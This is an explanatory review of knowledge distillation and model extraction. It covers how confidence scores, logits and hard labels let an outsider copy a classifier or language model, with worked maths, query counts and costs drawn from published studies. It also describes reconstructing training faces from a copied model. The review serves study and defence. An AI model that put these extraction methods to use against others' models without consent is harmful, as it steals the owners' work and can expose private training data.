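# Copying neural networks from their outputs: distillation and extraction from confidence scores and hard labels

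## What are distillation and model extraction, and what counts as a copy?

Distillation and model extraction both build one neural network from the outputs of another. In distillation, a developer trains a network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). In model extraction, which security researchers also call model stealing, someone who can only send queries to a network rebuilds it, or its behaviour, from the replies. The two overlap heavily, because an outsider can copy a secret model with the same procedure developers use to make their own models cheaper to run. How good the outsider's copy is depends a great deal on how much information each reply contains, and also on what counts as a copy.

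### What a network returns

The simplest case is a classifier, a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes (for example cat, dog or rabbit). A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by a table of weights, adds further numbers called biases, and passes the sums through a fixed non-linear function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a collection of labelled examples.

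The last layer produces one raw number for each class, the logit, which can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities, or confidence scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a photograph produces logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for rabbit. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The service that runs the network may return all of these numbers, or only the name of the top class, "cat", which is called a hard label.

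A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words, and there are often tens of thousands of them or more. Given the text so far, the network computes a logit for every token, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. A program picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A paragraph from a chatbot is therefore a sequence of classifier answers without their probabilities. These answers are close to hard labels, except that the draw does not always pick the most likely token. This similarity makes experiments on image classifiers relevant to chatbots, though it is harder to tell whether their results hold at the scale of a language model.

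### Compression and theft

Research on copying began with spam filters. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) showed how a spammer who sees only whether a filter blocks each message can find one that gets through with close to the fewest possible changes. The spammer doesn't need a perfect copy of the filter to do this. In 2006 Cristian Bucila, Rich Caruana and a colleague used copying to make models smaller. They ran unlabelled data through a large ensemble of models, recorded its scores, and trained a single small network on them, in some cases with a thousand times fewer parameters. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) generalised the method by training on probabilities softened with a "temperature", and called it distillation. A year later, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tested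 attacks on commercial prediction services. The team put its own models on Amazon's and BigML's platforms to stand in for a victim's, then queried them from outside until it had copies that matched on every input it tried. Copying one model on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying one on BigML took 4,013 queries. These models were logistic regressions and decision trees, which are much simpler than neural networks. The team also extracted some neural networks, but only on its own machines.

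The clearest difference between extraction and distillation as its inventors meant it is whether the model's owner consents; the computation is the same. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes distillation as the technique used in extraction attacks, where the copier queries a model, collects the replies and trains a student on them. Google offers distillation to its cloud customers, but its terms of service forbid distilling its Gemini models without permission.

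But an owner who consents to the copying can also provide things that change what is technically possible, such as the training data. Hinton and his co-authors found that the teacher's original training set worked well for teaching the student too, especially if the student also learned from the correct labels. A copier rarely has that set. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of how researchers design and test these attacks, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) note that work on distillation commonly assumes access to both the original data and the teacher's insides. Only the variants that can work from a finished teacher's outputs are usable for stealing. The copier has to find inputs somewhere: more data of the original kind, pictures from a related field, unrelated pictures, or synthetic ones if there is nothing else.

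The number of queries also differs. An owner can run the teacher as often as the hardware allows, while a copier pays for each answer and may lose the account if the provider notices an odd pattern. Tramèr and colleagues recorded Google's minimum price in 2016 as 50 cents per thousand predictions, or $500 per million. Query budgets in the papers that Oliynyk and her co-authors reviewed range from under 10,000 to over a million. These budgets are upper limits that the teams set themselves, and a copy may have stopped improving long before reaching them.

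Distillation and extraction therefore overlap, but either can happen without the other. An owner who trains a smaller model on the outputs of their own larger one distils without extracting. Someone who trains a student on the outputs of another party's model does both. Someone who treats those outputs as equations and solves them for the weights extracts without distilling. Stealing the weights file from a server involves neither.

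### Five levels of access

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, sorted copiers by how much the original returns for each query. For the photograph above, the five levels look like this:

| Level of access | What the copier receives |
|---|---|
| Label | cat |
| Label with its score | cat 0.84 |
| Top-K scores (here K = 2) | cat 0.84, dog 0.11 |
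| All scores | cat 0.84, dog 0.11, rabbit 0.04 |
| Logits | cat 4, dog 2, rabbit 1 |

With only three classes, the top two scores determine the third, since the three add up to 1. With a thousand classes, the top five scores leave 995 unknown. The copier learns only the total of those 995 and that none of them is larger than the fifth score.

A service that returns all its confidence scores to many decimal places reveals nearly everything that the logits contain. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities equals the gap between their logits. For the rounded scores, ln(0.84/0.11) is about 2.03, while the true gap is 2, and the error comes entirely from rounding. The scores can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every logit, because logits of 14, 12 and 11 produce exactly the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1.

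It was once normal for services to return high-precision confidence scores. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all did so when Tramèr and colleagues examined them. The team also tested whether withholding the scores would prevent copying. For several kinds of model, attacks that used only labels still produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. A few services also return explanations, which are not listed in the table, with each answer, such as a map of the pixels that most influenced it. Oliynyk and colleagues treat these as a separate kind of output, and found that few researchers had studied how they could be used to copy a model.

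### Three standards for a copy

Jagielski and colleagues also separated three goals that earlier work had tended to run together. Task accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Functional equivalence requires the copy's output to equal the original's on every possible input. If f is the original, g the copy, and yᵢ the correct label for the i-th of N test inputs, then:

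- task accuracy = (number of inputs with g(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N
- fidelity = (number of inputs with g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / N
- functional equivalence: g(x) = f(x) for all x

Suppose an original model labels eight of ten photographs correctly and mistakes two dogs for cats. A copy that labels all ten correctly has a task accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 80%, because it disagrees with the original on the two dogs. A copy that repeats all of the original's answers, including the two mistakes, has a task accuracy of 80% and a fidelity of 100%. A third copy that mislabels two other photographs instead also has a task accuracy of 80%, but it agrees with the original on only six of the ten, a difference that can be hidden if a report gives only the copy's accuracy.

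The right standard depends on the copier's goal. A rival who wants a working product needs accuracy, and benefits if the student corrects some of the teacher's mistakes. An attacker who wants to fool the original, for example to get malware past a detector, needs fidelity, because testing attacks privately on a copy helps little unless the copy fails on the same inputs as the original.

Even the copy with perfect fidelity on the ten photographs may not be functionally equivalent to the original. It might label a square of random static "rabbit" where the original labels it "dog". Or it might match the original's label on every input but give different scores. For example, doubling all the logits never changes the top class, but it raises the cat's score from 0.84 to 0.98. Only someone who can see the scores could tell these two networks apart.

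A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured on. Jagielski and colleagues copied a network that sorts small pictures of clothing. They gave the copier the original's training inputs and varied only the random elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures, 67.1% on pictures altered to mislead the network, and 60.2% on random noise. They concluded that even a copier with the exact training set could not get past about 93.4%. That limit applies only to one small dataset and one way of training; on photographs of house numbers, the same team's copies reached 97.6%. The limit arises because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different functions, which also happens with other datasets and training methods. The functions differ most where there are few training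 examples.

There are also proofs that functional equivalence can be hard to achieve. Jagielski and his co-authors constructed networks that output zero everywhere except in one tiny region, so a copier can detect the region only by happening to query a point inside it. With 256 possible values per pixel, copying such a network with only nine hidden units takes on the order of 17 million queries. These networks are contrived, and the same paper also recovers the weights of ordinary trained networks with one hidden layer. Its theorem shows that checking whether two networks compute the same function, even when all their weights are known, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, summarises the work more broadly, as showing that functionally equivalent extraction is itself NP-hard. NIST also uses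 "functionally equivalent" for a copy with similar performance on the task, which is much closer to task accuracy.

### Why the exact weights stay out of reach

An even stricter standard would require recovering the original's exact weights. No number of queries can identify them, because many different sets of weights compute the same function.

Networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, a ReLU unit might compute max(0, 2x + 1), with the next layer multiplying its output by 6. Doubling the unit's weight and bias and halving the multiplier gives max(0, 4x + 2) with a multiplier of 3. Both versions contribute 18 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, and they agree at every other x. Any positive factor works in place of 2, so this one unit has infinitely many equivalent versions. The units in a layer can also be reordered if their connections move with them, and ten units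 have 3,628,800 possible orders. A network can also contain dead units, which never affect the output, so their weights can't be recovered from it.

A copier can therefore recover, at most, one of the networks that behave identically to the original. Jagielski and colleagues call exact extraction, the strongest attack anyone could define, a strawman because it is impossible for many kinds of network, including ReLU networks. The copier loses little, since a reordered, rescaled network gives the same answers as the original. Labels alone reveal even less about the weights. Lowd and Meek observed that multiplying all of a spam filter's weights and its threshold by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, so they fixed one weight at 1 or −1 and measured the rest relative to it.

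### What "smaller" means

A smaller student can have fewer parameters, need less computation per answer, or both. In a plain network, each weight is used in one multiplication per answer, so having fewer parameters also means less computation. The handwriting recogniser that Hinton and colleagues used as a teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units, and the student had two of 800. This reduced the number of weights from about 2.4 million to 1.3 million, and the computation per answer fell in proportion. However, some large language models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a student could need less computation than its teacher while taking up just as much memory.

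An owner distils a model to make it faster and cheaper to run. Training can take months on a large cluster, but a model that serves many users has to answer quickly and cheaply. A copier may want the same savings, to sell a rival service or run the copy on modest hardware. But a copier who cares about fidelity has reason to prefer a student at least as large as the original, because a student that is too small cannot match the teacher's scores however long it trains. The copier often has to guess the original's size. A copier who solves for the weights directly necessarily gets a network of the same size as the original.

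### The open question

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024, revised 2025) still listed extraction as an unsolved problem and called for research to "quantify threats" from it and defend against it. Accusations of extraction have grown since then. In September 2026, US security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had drawn billions of tokens from American models, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

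Academic research is less useful for judging such claims than its volume suggests. Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers that introduce methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them aimed at image classifiers. They sorted those 47 into 24 possible situations, based on what data the copier has, what the original returns, and whether the copy shares the original's design. A quarter of the situations had no papers and none had more than 11, so only a small fraction of the results can be compared fairly. No single measure of success appeared in every paper. The most common test dataset, used in 38 of them, was CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes.

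## What does a confidence score reveal that a label does not?

Unlike a label, confidence scores show how close every other class came to the winning one. For most networks, this makes each example more useful for training a copy. If the model is simple enough, someone can calculate its weights directly from the scores.

### Softening the scores

The cat photograph in the previous section had logits of 4, 2 and 1, and scores of 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for rabbit. A student trained on the scores learns that the picture shows a cat, as it would from the label, but also that this cat looks more like a dog than a rabbit. Hinton and colleagues argued that the relative scores of wrong answers contain a lot of what a network has learned. For example, a network will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake the BMW for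 a carrot.

Such comparisons are hard to learn from directly, because a well-trained network gives wrong answers almost no probability. In the paper's example, one handwritten 2 has a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and for another 2 it is the other way round. Numbers that close to zero barely affect training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided the teacher's logits v by a temperature T before applying the softmax:

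pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / (exp(v₁/T) + … + exp(vₙ/T))

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. At T = 4 the cat photograph's logits become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and its scores become about 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23. Cat still comes first, but dog and rabbit now share more than half the probability. For the handwritten 2, a temperature of 20 shrinks the million-to-one ratio between "2" and "3" to about two to one.

A copier who receives all the scores can do this softening without the owner's help, since the logarithms of the scores are the logits plus a constant. But if the service rounds scores to five decimal places, a score of one in a billion becomes zero, and the copier can't recover it by changing the temperature.

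The student has its own logits z, which give softened probabilities q at the same temperature. Training minimises a weighted average of two terms:

loss = w · T² · C(p, q) + (1 − w) · C(y, q′)

Here C(p, q) = −(p₁ ln q₁ + … + pₙ ln qₙ) is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when q equals p. In the second term, y puts probability 1 on the correct class, and q′ is the student's output at T = 1. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with much less weight on the second term than on the first. A copier without correct labels has to leave the second term out. Once trained, the student runs at T = 1.

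The gradient shows how each example changes the student:

∂C/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T

Training moves each logit against its gradient. Suppose the student starts with all its logits at zero, so each class gets a probability of 1/3. With the label "cat", the gradients for dog and rabbit are both 0.33, and both logits fall equally. With the scores at T = 1, the gradients are 0.22 for dog and 0.29 for rabbit, so the rabbit logit falls more than the dog logit, and the student starts to separate the two wrong answers from the first step.

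When T is large compared with the logits, exp(v/T) is close to 1 + v/T. If both sets of logits average zero, which is allowed because adding a constant changes nothing, the gradient simplifies to

∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(nT²)

This is the gradient of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², apart from the constant in front. High-temperature distillation therefore amounts to matching the logits directly, which is how Caruana and his colleagues had trained their compressed models. The approximation is already reasonably close at T = 4 in the cat example, where the exact gradients are −0.037, 0.010 and 0.027 and the formula gives −0.035, 0.007 and 0.028. The formula also shows why the loss includes a factor of T², which keeps the softened term from shrinking as the temperature rises.

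Raising the temperature doesn't always help the student. Matching logits gives full weight to very negative ones, which may be mostly noise because the teacher's training hardly constrained them. On handwritten digits, Hinton and his co-authors found that all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly best.

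### What students learned from them

The digit experiment used 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The teacher made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's scores at a temperature of 20. The teacher had been trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, and the smaller network got most of the benefit of that training without being trained on any shifted images itself.

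The comparison slightly overstates distillation's benefit, because the network that made 146 errors had no protection against overfitting, and softened targets provide some. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the theory, attributes part of distillation's benefit to this kind of smoothing, which does not depend on which classes resemble each other.

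Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, yet the student still labelled 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly, which smoothing can't explain. Most of its mistakes came from a bias for the class "3" that was far too low. Raising that bias by 3.5 brought its accuracy on 3s to 98.6%, though this figure is somewhat optimistic because the team chose the correction using the test set. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. A student that saw only 7s and 8s got 47.3% of the test images wrong, or 13.2% after a similar correction.

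A copier can benefit in the same way. Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021), in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, copied a classifier of clothing pictures from its scores without showing the copy any ankle boots. The copy still recognised 92.9% of ankle boots. This fell to 86.0% when they also removed lookalikes, which were pictures that the original gave more than a 10% chance of being an ankle boot. With eight of the ten classes missing, the figure was 68.7%, and it fell to 16.9% when the lookalikes were removed too.

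Hinton and colleagues also tested a speech recogniser of about 85 million parameters, which assigned short slices of sound to 14,000 classes. One network trained on labels got 58.9% of slices right, an average of ten such networks got 61.1%, and a single network distilled from the ten got 60.8%. In a second test, they used only 3% of the training data, about 20 million examples. A network trained on the labels reached 44.5% before it began to overfit. A network trained on the scores of one that had seen all the data reached 57.0%, because those scores carried information learned from the other 97%.

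### Why probabilities steady the training signal

*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) explains the benefit by treating an ordinary training label as a random draw. Suppose a picture is ambiguous, and of all the pictures like it, 84% show cats, 11% dogs and 4% rabbits (percentages are rounded). The training set contains only one label for that picture, which might be "dog".

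A student that currently gives cat, dog and rabbit probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.69 if the label is cat, 1.20 if dog and 1.61 if rabbit. If it trains on the true probabilities instead, its loss is always the weighted average, 0.79. Both kinds of target give the same average loss over many examples, but the labels add noise. Menon and his co-authors prove that, for any fixed student, true probabilities reduce the variance of the measured loss unless every label that could occur gives the same loss, in which case the variance is unchanged. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this follows from a standard rule that splits variance into a part due to differences between pictures and a part due to which label happens to be drawn. True probabilities remove the second part. The paper also objects that lower variance doesn't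 by itself explain why the student becomes more accurate.

Part of the answer may lie in the gradient, which is q − p at T = 1. If a student has already reached the true probabilities, a "cat" label still pushes its cat logit up by 0.16, and a "dog" label pushes it down by 0.84. These pushes cancel on average but never stop. When the targets are the true probabilities, every push is zero. In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) prove a version of this for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method. They assume, among other things, that the student is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

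The advantage of probabilities over labels should be largest when examples are scarce. Menon and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true probabilities they knew. With few examples, logistic regression learned noticeably better from probabilities than from labels, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew.

### When the scores mislead

A real teacher's probabilities only approximate the true ones. Menon and colleagues bound the squared error in the student's training objective by two terms. The first is a variance that shrinks as the number of examples N grows. The second depends on the distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, and more examples don't reduce it. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a poor teacher must do harm.

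Two experiments suggest that the quality of a teacher's probabilities can affect how well its student learns, apart from the teacher's accuracy. In the first, image classifiers of increasing depth each taught the same 8-layer student. The deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. The second used artificial data and teachers that gave identical labels, and so were equally accurate, but whose probabilities were distorted to different degrees. The teacher with undistorted probabilities produced the best student.

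The most common fault in confidence scores is overconfidence. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Deep networks often give 99% where 80% would be accurate, which makes their scores nearly as uninformative as labels. Raising the temperature can partly correct this. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared many teachers and found that their calibration error accounted for 90% to 92% of the variation in student accuracy, while their own accuracy accounted for 56% to 68%. That is a correlation, but Morad and colleagues also changed the teachers directly, and teachers built to give better probabilities raised student accuracy by up to 4.27%.

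All of this applies to a student meant to make correct predictions. A copier who wants fidelity is trying to match the original model, so even an overconfident score is exactly the output the copy should reproduce. Poor calibration does this copier very little harm unless the service rounds its scores, since 0.9999 and 0.99999 may then both be returned as 1.00.

The idea of labels as noisy draws also does not fully explain why scores help. Handwritten digits are seldom ambiguous, yet scores halved the student's errors on them. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, made a similar objection to an earlier theory and studied a noiseless case in which both teacher and student are linear.

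### Solving for a linear model

A logistic regression with two classes multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds a bias β, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

Rearranging gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β

The copier chose x and received p, so each answer gives a linear equation in the d weights and the bias. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that d + 1 suitable queries determine all of them. The simplest choice is to query all zeros first. If the score is 0.27, then β = ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1. Setting only the first input to 1 might then give 0.88, so w₁ + β is about 2 and w₁ is about 3. One more query for each remaining input completes the copy, for a total of 21 queries when d = 20.

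With labels alone, the copier has to search for points where the label changes. It starts with two inputs that have different labels and queries the point halfway between them. One half of the line still has different labels at its ends, so the copier keeps that half and repeats. Twenty queries locate the boundary to within about a millionth of the original distance. Twenty such points determine a linear boundary in 20 dimensions, and finding them takes 400 queries. Labelling the end points takes another 21 if all the lines share one end. The total is 421, about 20 times as many as with scores.

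Even then the copy is incomplete, because labels don't reveal the overall scale of the weights, as with Lowd and Meek's spam filters. In the example above, doubling every weight and the bias would change the scores from 0.27 and 0.88 to 0.12 and 0.98 but leave every label the same.

Phuong and Lampert show that a student doesn't need to solve the equations explicitly. In their model, which has no bias term, ordinary training on n scores recovers the teacher's exact weights once n reaches d. With fewer examples, the student learns the part of the weight vector that lies in the directions they cover. Adding examples never takes the student further from the teacher's direction, a guarantee that training on labels lacks. The proof also covers networks with several linear layers, but these can compute only what a single layer can. Phuong and Lampert only conjecture that something similar holds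 for real networks.

### Tests on working models

Tramèr and colleagues tried equation solving on models they had trained on public data. Copying a two-class logistic regression took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' scores differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. At Google's minimum price, each copy would have cost less than 10 cents.

The equations are no longer linear when the model has more than two classes or a hidden layer. The team solved them by adjusting a copy until its scores matched the original's, which is distillation at T = 1 with a student that has the same design as the original. For a five-class model with 530 unknowns, 265 queries were enough to reach 99.96% fidelity, because each answer supplies several equations. Neural networks were harder to copy because the search can settle on a solution that fits imperfectly. The averages below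 show what the team needed with and without scores.

| Original | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (100% fidelity) | 827 (over 99%) |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 20 units | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (99.2%) |

The 827 queries came from a method that trains a rough copy, finds inputs near the copy's boundary, queries those, and trains again. Searching along lines for the boundary, as Lowd and Meek had done, took about 2,050 queries but was more efficient when enough queries were allowed. On the neural networks, random queries did about as well as either method. These networks were tiny, and deep classifiers need separate treatment.

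On Amazon's service, the team also had to work out a hidden step that sorted numerical inputs into bins before applying the model. They found the bin edges by changing one input at a time until the score jumped, and then solved for the weights. Copying a model that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

BigML's decision trees needed a different approach, because a tree sorts inputs into a fixed set of end points, or leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same score. The team used this score to identify the leaf. By varying one feature of an input at a time and watching for the score to change, they worked out the tests the tree uses to sort inputs. Extracting a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries.

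Scores can also reveal training data. One unusual type of model computes its scores by comparing each input with stored training examples, so the examples are among the values an attacker has to solve for. Tramèr and colleagues did this and recovered recognisable handwritten digits. They also used 41,216 queries to copy a face recogniser with 412,160 parameters, then reconstructed the faces of all 40 people in its training set from the copy. Reconstructing the faces by querying the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries.

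Much of this depends on precise scores. Amazon returned scores with 16 significant digits, and BigML returned five decimal places. When the team rounded the scores of multi-class logistic regressions to four or five decimal places, the copies were just as good. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, though still far better than those made from labels.

### Getting scores back from labels

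Some services pick each answer at random, in proportion to its probability, as language models usually do. A copier can then send the same input many times and count. If "cat" comes back 840 times in 1,000, its probability is about 0.84. For N independent answers, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

For p = 0.84 and N = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.012, so the true value probably lies between 0.82 and 0.86. Repetition also recovers the overall scale, which fixed labels do not reveal.

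Estimating a probability by counting sampled answers takes many queries, because halving the error requires four times as many. Reducing the error to 0.00001, roughly the precision of BigML's five decimal places, would take about 1.3 billion answers to a single question. A class with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million answers, so counting is practically unable to recover the tiny scores from which Hinton's student model learned about 3s. If the service samples at its own temperature, the counts estimate the softened probabilities, and the copier must know that temperature to recover the original ones. Some language-model services return scores for their most likely tokens, which makes counting unnecessary for those tokens.

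None of this works on a classifier that always returns its top label, because repeating a query gives the same answer. With three classes, the answer "cat" shows only that cat has the highest score, which must be at least a third. Averaging over similar pictures doesn't help either. If the classifier gives a thousand ambiguous photographs a score of 0.84 for cat, it returns "cat" every time, and a student trained on those answers will learn to be far more certain than the original. People labelling the same photographs would call some of them dogs, and a student could learn the proportions from their labels.

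## How small can a copy be when the owner cooperates?

A smaller copy performs worse than the original, even when the owner provides full scores, the original training data and unlimited answers. In one recent family of language models, a student half its teacher's size scored a few points lower than the teacher on standard tests, and one about a twentieth the size lost half of the teacher's margin over random guessing.

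A copier who uses the same method with less information should usually do worse, so these results are a useful benchmark. But the comparison could fail in several ways. Most of this research aims for accuracy in a small student, while a copier may want fidelity and accept a large student. A copier can also use other sources of help, such as a second teacher or an openly published model as the student's starting point. Finally, a better training method could beat the published results.

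### From ensembles to BERT

Bucila, Caruana and their colleague achieved the earliest and largest compression, a thousandfold, in 2006. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) reports that it often caused no loss of accuracy. But the teachers were ensembles, large collections of models that pool their answers, and an ensemble has more redundancy to remove than a single network because its members duplicate much of each other's work.

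Ba and Caruana tested whether a network with one hidden layer could learn what deeper networks had learned. Their teacher for recognising speech sounds was an ensemble of nine networks with about 125 million parameters in total and an error rate of 18.5%. A student with 12 million parameters reached 21.6%, and a similar network trained on the correct labels reached 23.1%. Distillation therefore closed about a third of the gap to a teacher ten times as large. A student with 180 million parameters, more than the teacher had, reached 20.0%. Ba and Caruana attributed the remaining gap to a shortage of unlabelled recordings.

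On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their best student needed about 70 million parameters, far more than its teacher. The teacher's layers were convolutional, meaning they reuse the same few weights at every position in the picture. The student had only one such layer, and its error rate was 14.2%, compared with the teacher's 11.0%. A follow-up, *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), concluded that accurate students for this task need several convolutional layers. A copier who guesses the wrong design may therefore end up with a larger or less accurate copy.

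*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) applied distillation to a general-purpose language model. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is trained to fill in missing words and can then learn other tasks from labelled examples. The student had 66 million parameters to BERT's 110 million and ran 60% faster. It averaged 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, compared with 79.5 for BERT.

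The team describes this as keeping 97% of BERT's performance, but the loss was uneven. The score for judging the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 92.7 to 91.3, while the score for deciding whether one sentence follows from another fell from 69.3 to 59.9. Guessing gets about 50 on the second test, so the student lost roughly half of BERT's advantage over guessing.

DistilBERT also depended on access that a copier lacks. Sanh and colleagues built the student from every second layer of BERT and trained it to match BERT's internal activations as well as its output scores. Starting from random weights instead lowered the student's benchmark score by 3.69 points, more than the difference between student and teacher.

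### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Students sometimes get worse as their teachers improve, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) used teachers of different depths to train an 18-layer classifier on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Teacher | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error when distillation stops early |
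|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.24% | – |
| 18 layers | 30.24% | 30.57% | 29.01% |
| 34 layers | 26.70% | 30.79% | 29.16% |
| 50 layers | 23.85% | 30.95% | 29.35% |

In Cho and Hariharan's experiments, the student did slightly worse with any of the three teachers than when trained on labels alone. Distillation helped early in training but hurt later, apparently because the student was too small to fit both the teacher's scores and the correct labels. When they dropped the scores partway through and finished on the labels, every distilled student beat the one trained without a teacher, though the weakest teacher still produced the best student. A copier without correct labels can't switch to them in this way.

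Higher temperatures didn't remove the effect, so overconfident scores are probably not the main cause. On CIFAR-10, one small student disagreed with a moderately wide teacher on 4.05% of test pictures and with a much wider one on 4.81%. Cho and Hariharan concluded that small students could not reproduce what the largest teachers compute. They had more success when they stopped the teacher's training early, another option only the owner has.

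Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, saw the same rise and fall when they trained a student with two convolutional layers from teachers with four to ten. They proposed distilling the teacher into a medium-sized "assistant" first, and then the assistant into the student. On ImageNet the student's accuracy was 65.20% without a teacher, 66.60% with direct distillation and 67.36% with an assistant.

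Cho and Hariharan had tried the same idea and found it no better than direct distillation. The two teams used different networks, and Mirzadeh's team searched for the best temperature and loss weights in each case, while Cho and Hariharan kept theirs fixed. All of the assistant's gains over direct distillation were below one point, so it is hard to say how much of them would remain if the experiments were repeated. But a copier could easily try it, because once they have a large copy, they can distil it into smaller ones without querying the original again.

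### Ten thousand passes through the data

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, blamed much of the loss on training too briefly and on a common shortcut. Developers usually give a student a different random crop of each picture on every pass through the data. To save computing, many run the teacher only once per picture and reuse its scores, which then don't match the crop the student receives. Beyer's team ran the teacher on the same crop as the student, blended pairs of pictures to create new inputs, and trained for up to 9,600 passes.

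The teacher was 83.0% accurate on ImageNet and needed about ten times as much computation per picture as the student, a 50-layer network. The student reached 80.30% after 300 passes through the training data, 81.54% after 1,200 and 82.31% after 9,600. When it was trained on stored teacher scores, it began to overfit after 600 passes. The same network also overfit when trained on labels for as long, and its results were much worse.

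These results show no sign of a capacity gap. A teacher that took higher-resolution images as input and was 83.7% accurate raised the student's accuracy to 82.64%, and averaging the two teachers raised it to 82.82%. This is only a mild test, because the higher-resolution teacher was no larger than the first.

The recipe would be very expensive for a copier. Each pass needs a fresh answer for each of 1.28 million pictures, so 9,600 passes take about 12 billion queries, which would cost about $6 million at Google's minimum price in 2016. Even 300 passes would take 384 million queries and cost about $190,000, far beyond the usual budgets in extraction research. The copier also needs the right pictures. A student trained only on photographs of food, using the teacher's scores for which pet breed each one resembled, later identified about 30% of real pets correctly. That is far better than guessing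 among 37 breeds, but not accurate enough for a useful product.

### Accuracy without agreement

A student with 82.3% accuracy could disagree with its 83.0% teacher on more than a third of the pictures if the two got different pictures wrong. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured directly how often students agree with their teachers in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* and found the agreement surprisingly low.

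They began with an easy case, a small digit recogniser and a student with the same design. Given enough images, the student's predictions matched the teacher's on over 99% of test digits. They then tried a 56-layer classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The student again had the teacher's design, so it could in principle match every score, but agreement stayed below 80% even after the team added artificial pictures to the training set.

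Greater agreement with the teacher did not always make the student more accurate. The CIFAR-100 student was at first more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree. As the artificial pictures increased their agreement, the student's accuracy fell. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which gave the student more to learn, accuracy rose slightly with agreement. The highest agreement with a five-network ensemble was about 86%.

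Part of that agreement came from accuracy rather than copying, since two accurate classifiers give the same answer whenever both are right. Students distilled from a different teacher often agreed with the original nearly as much as its own students did. A copy with 86% fidelity may therefore reproduce very little that is specific to the original.

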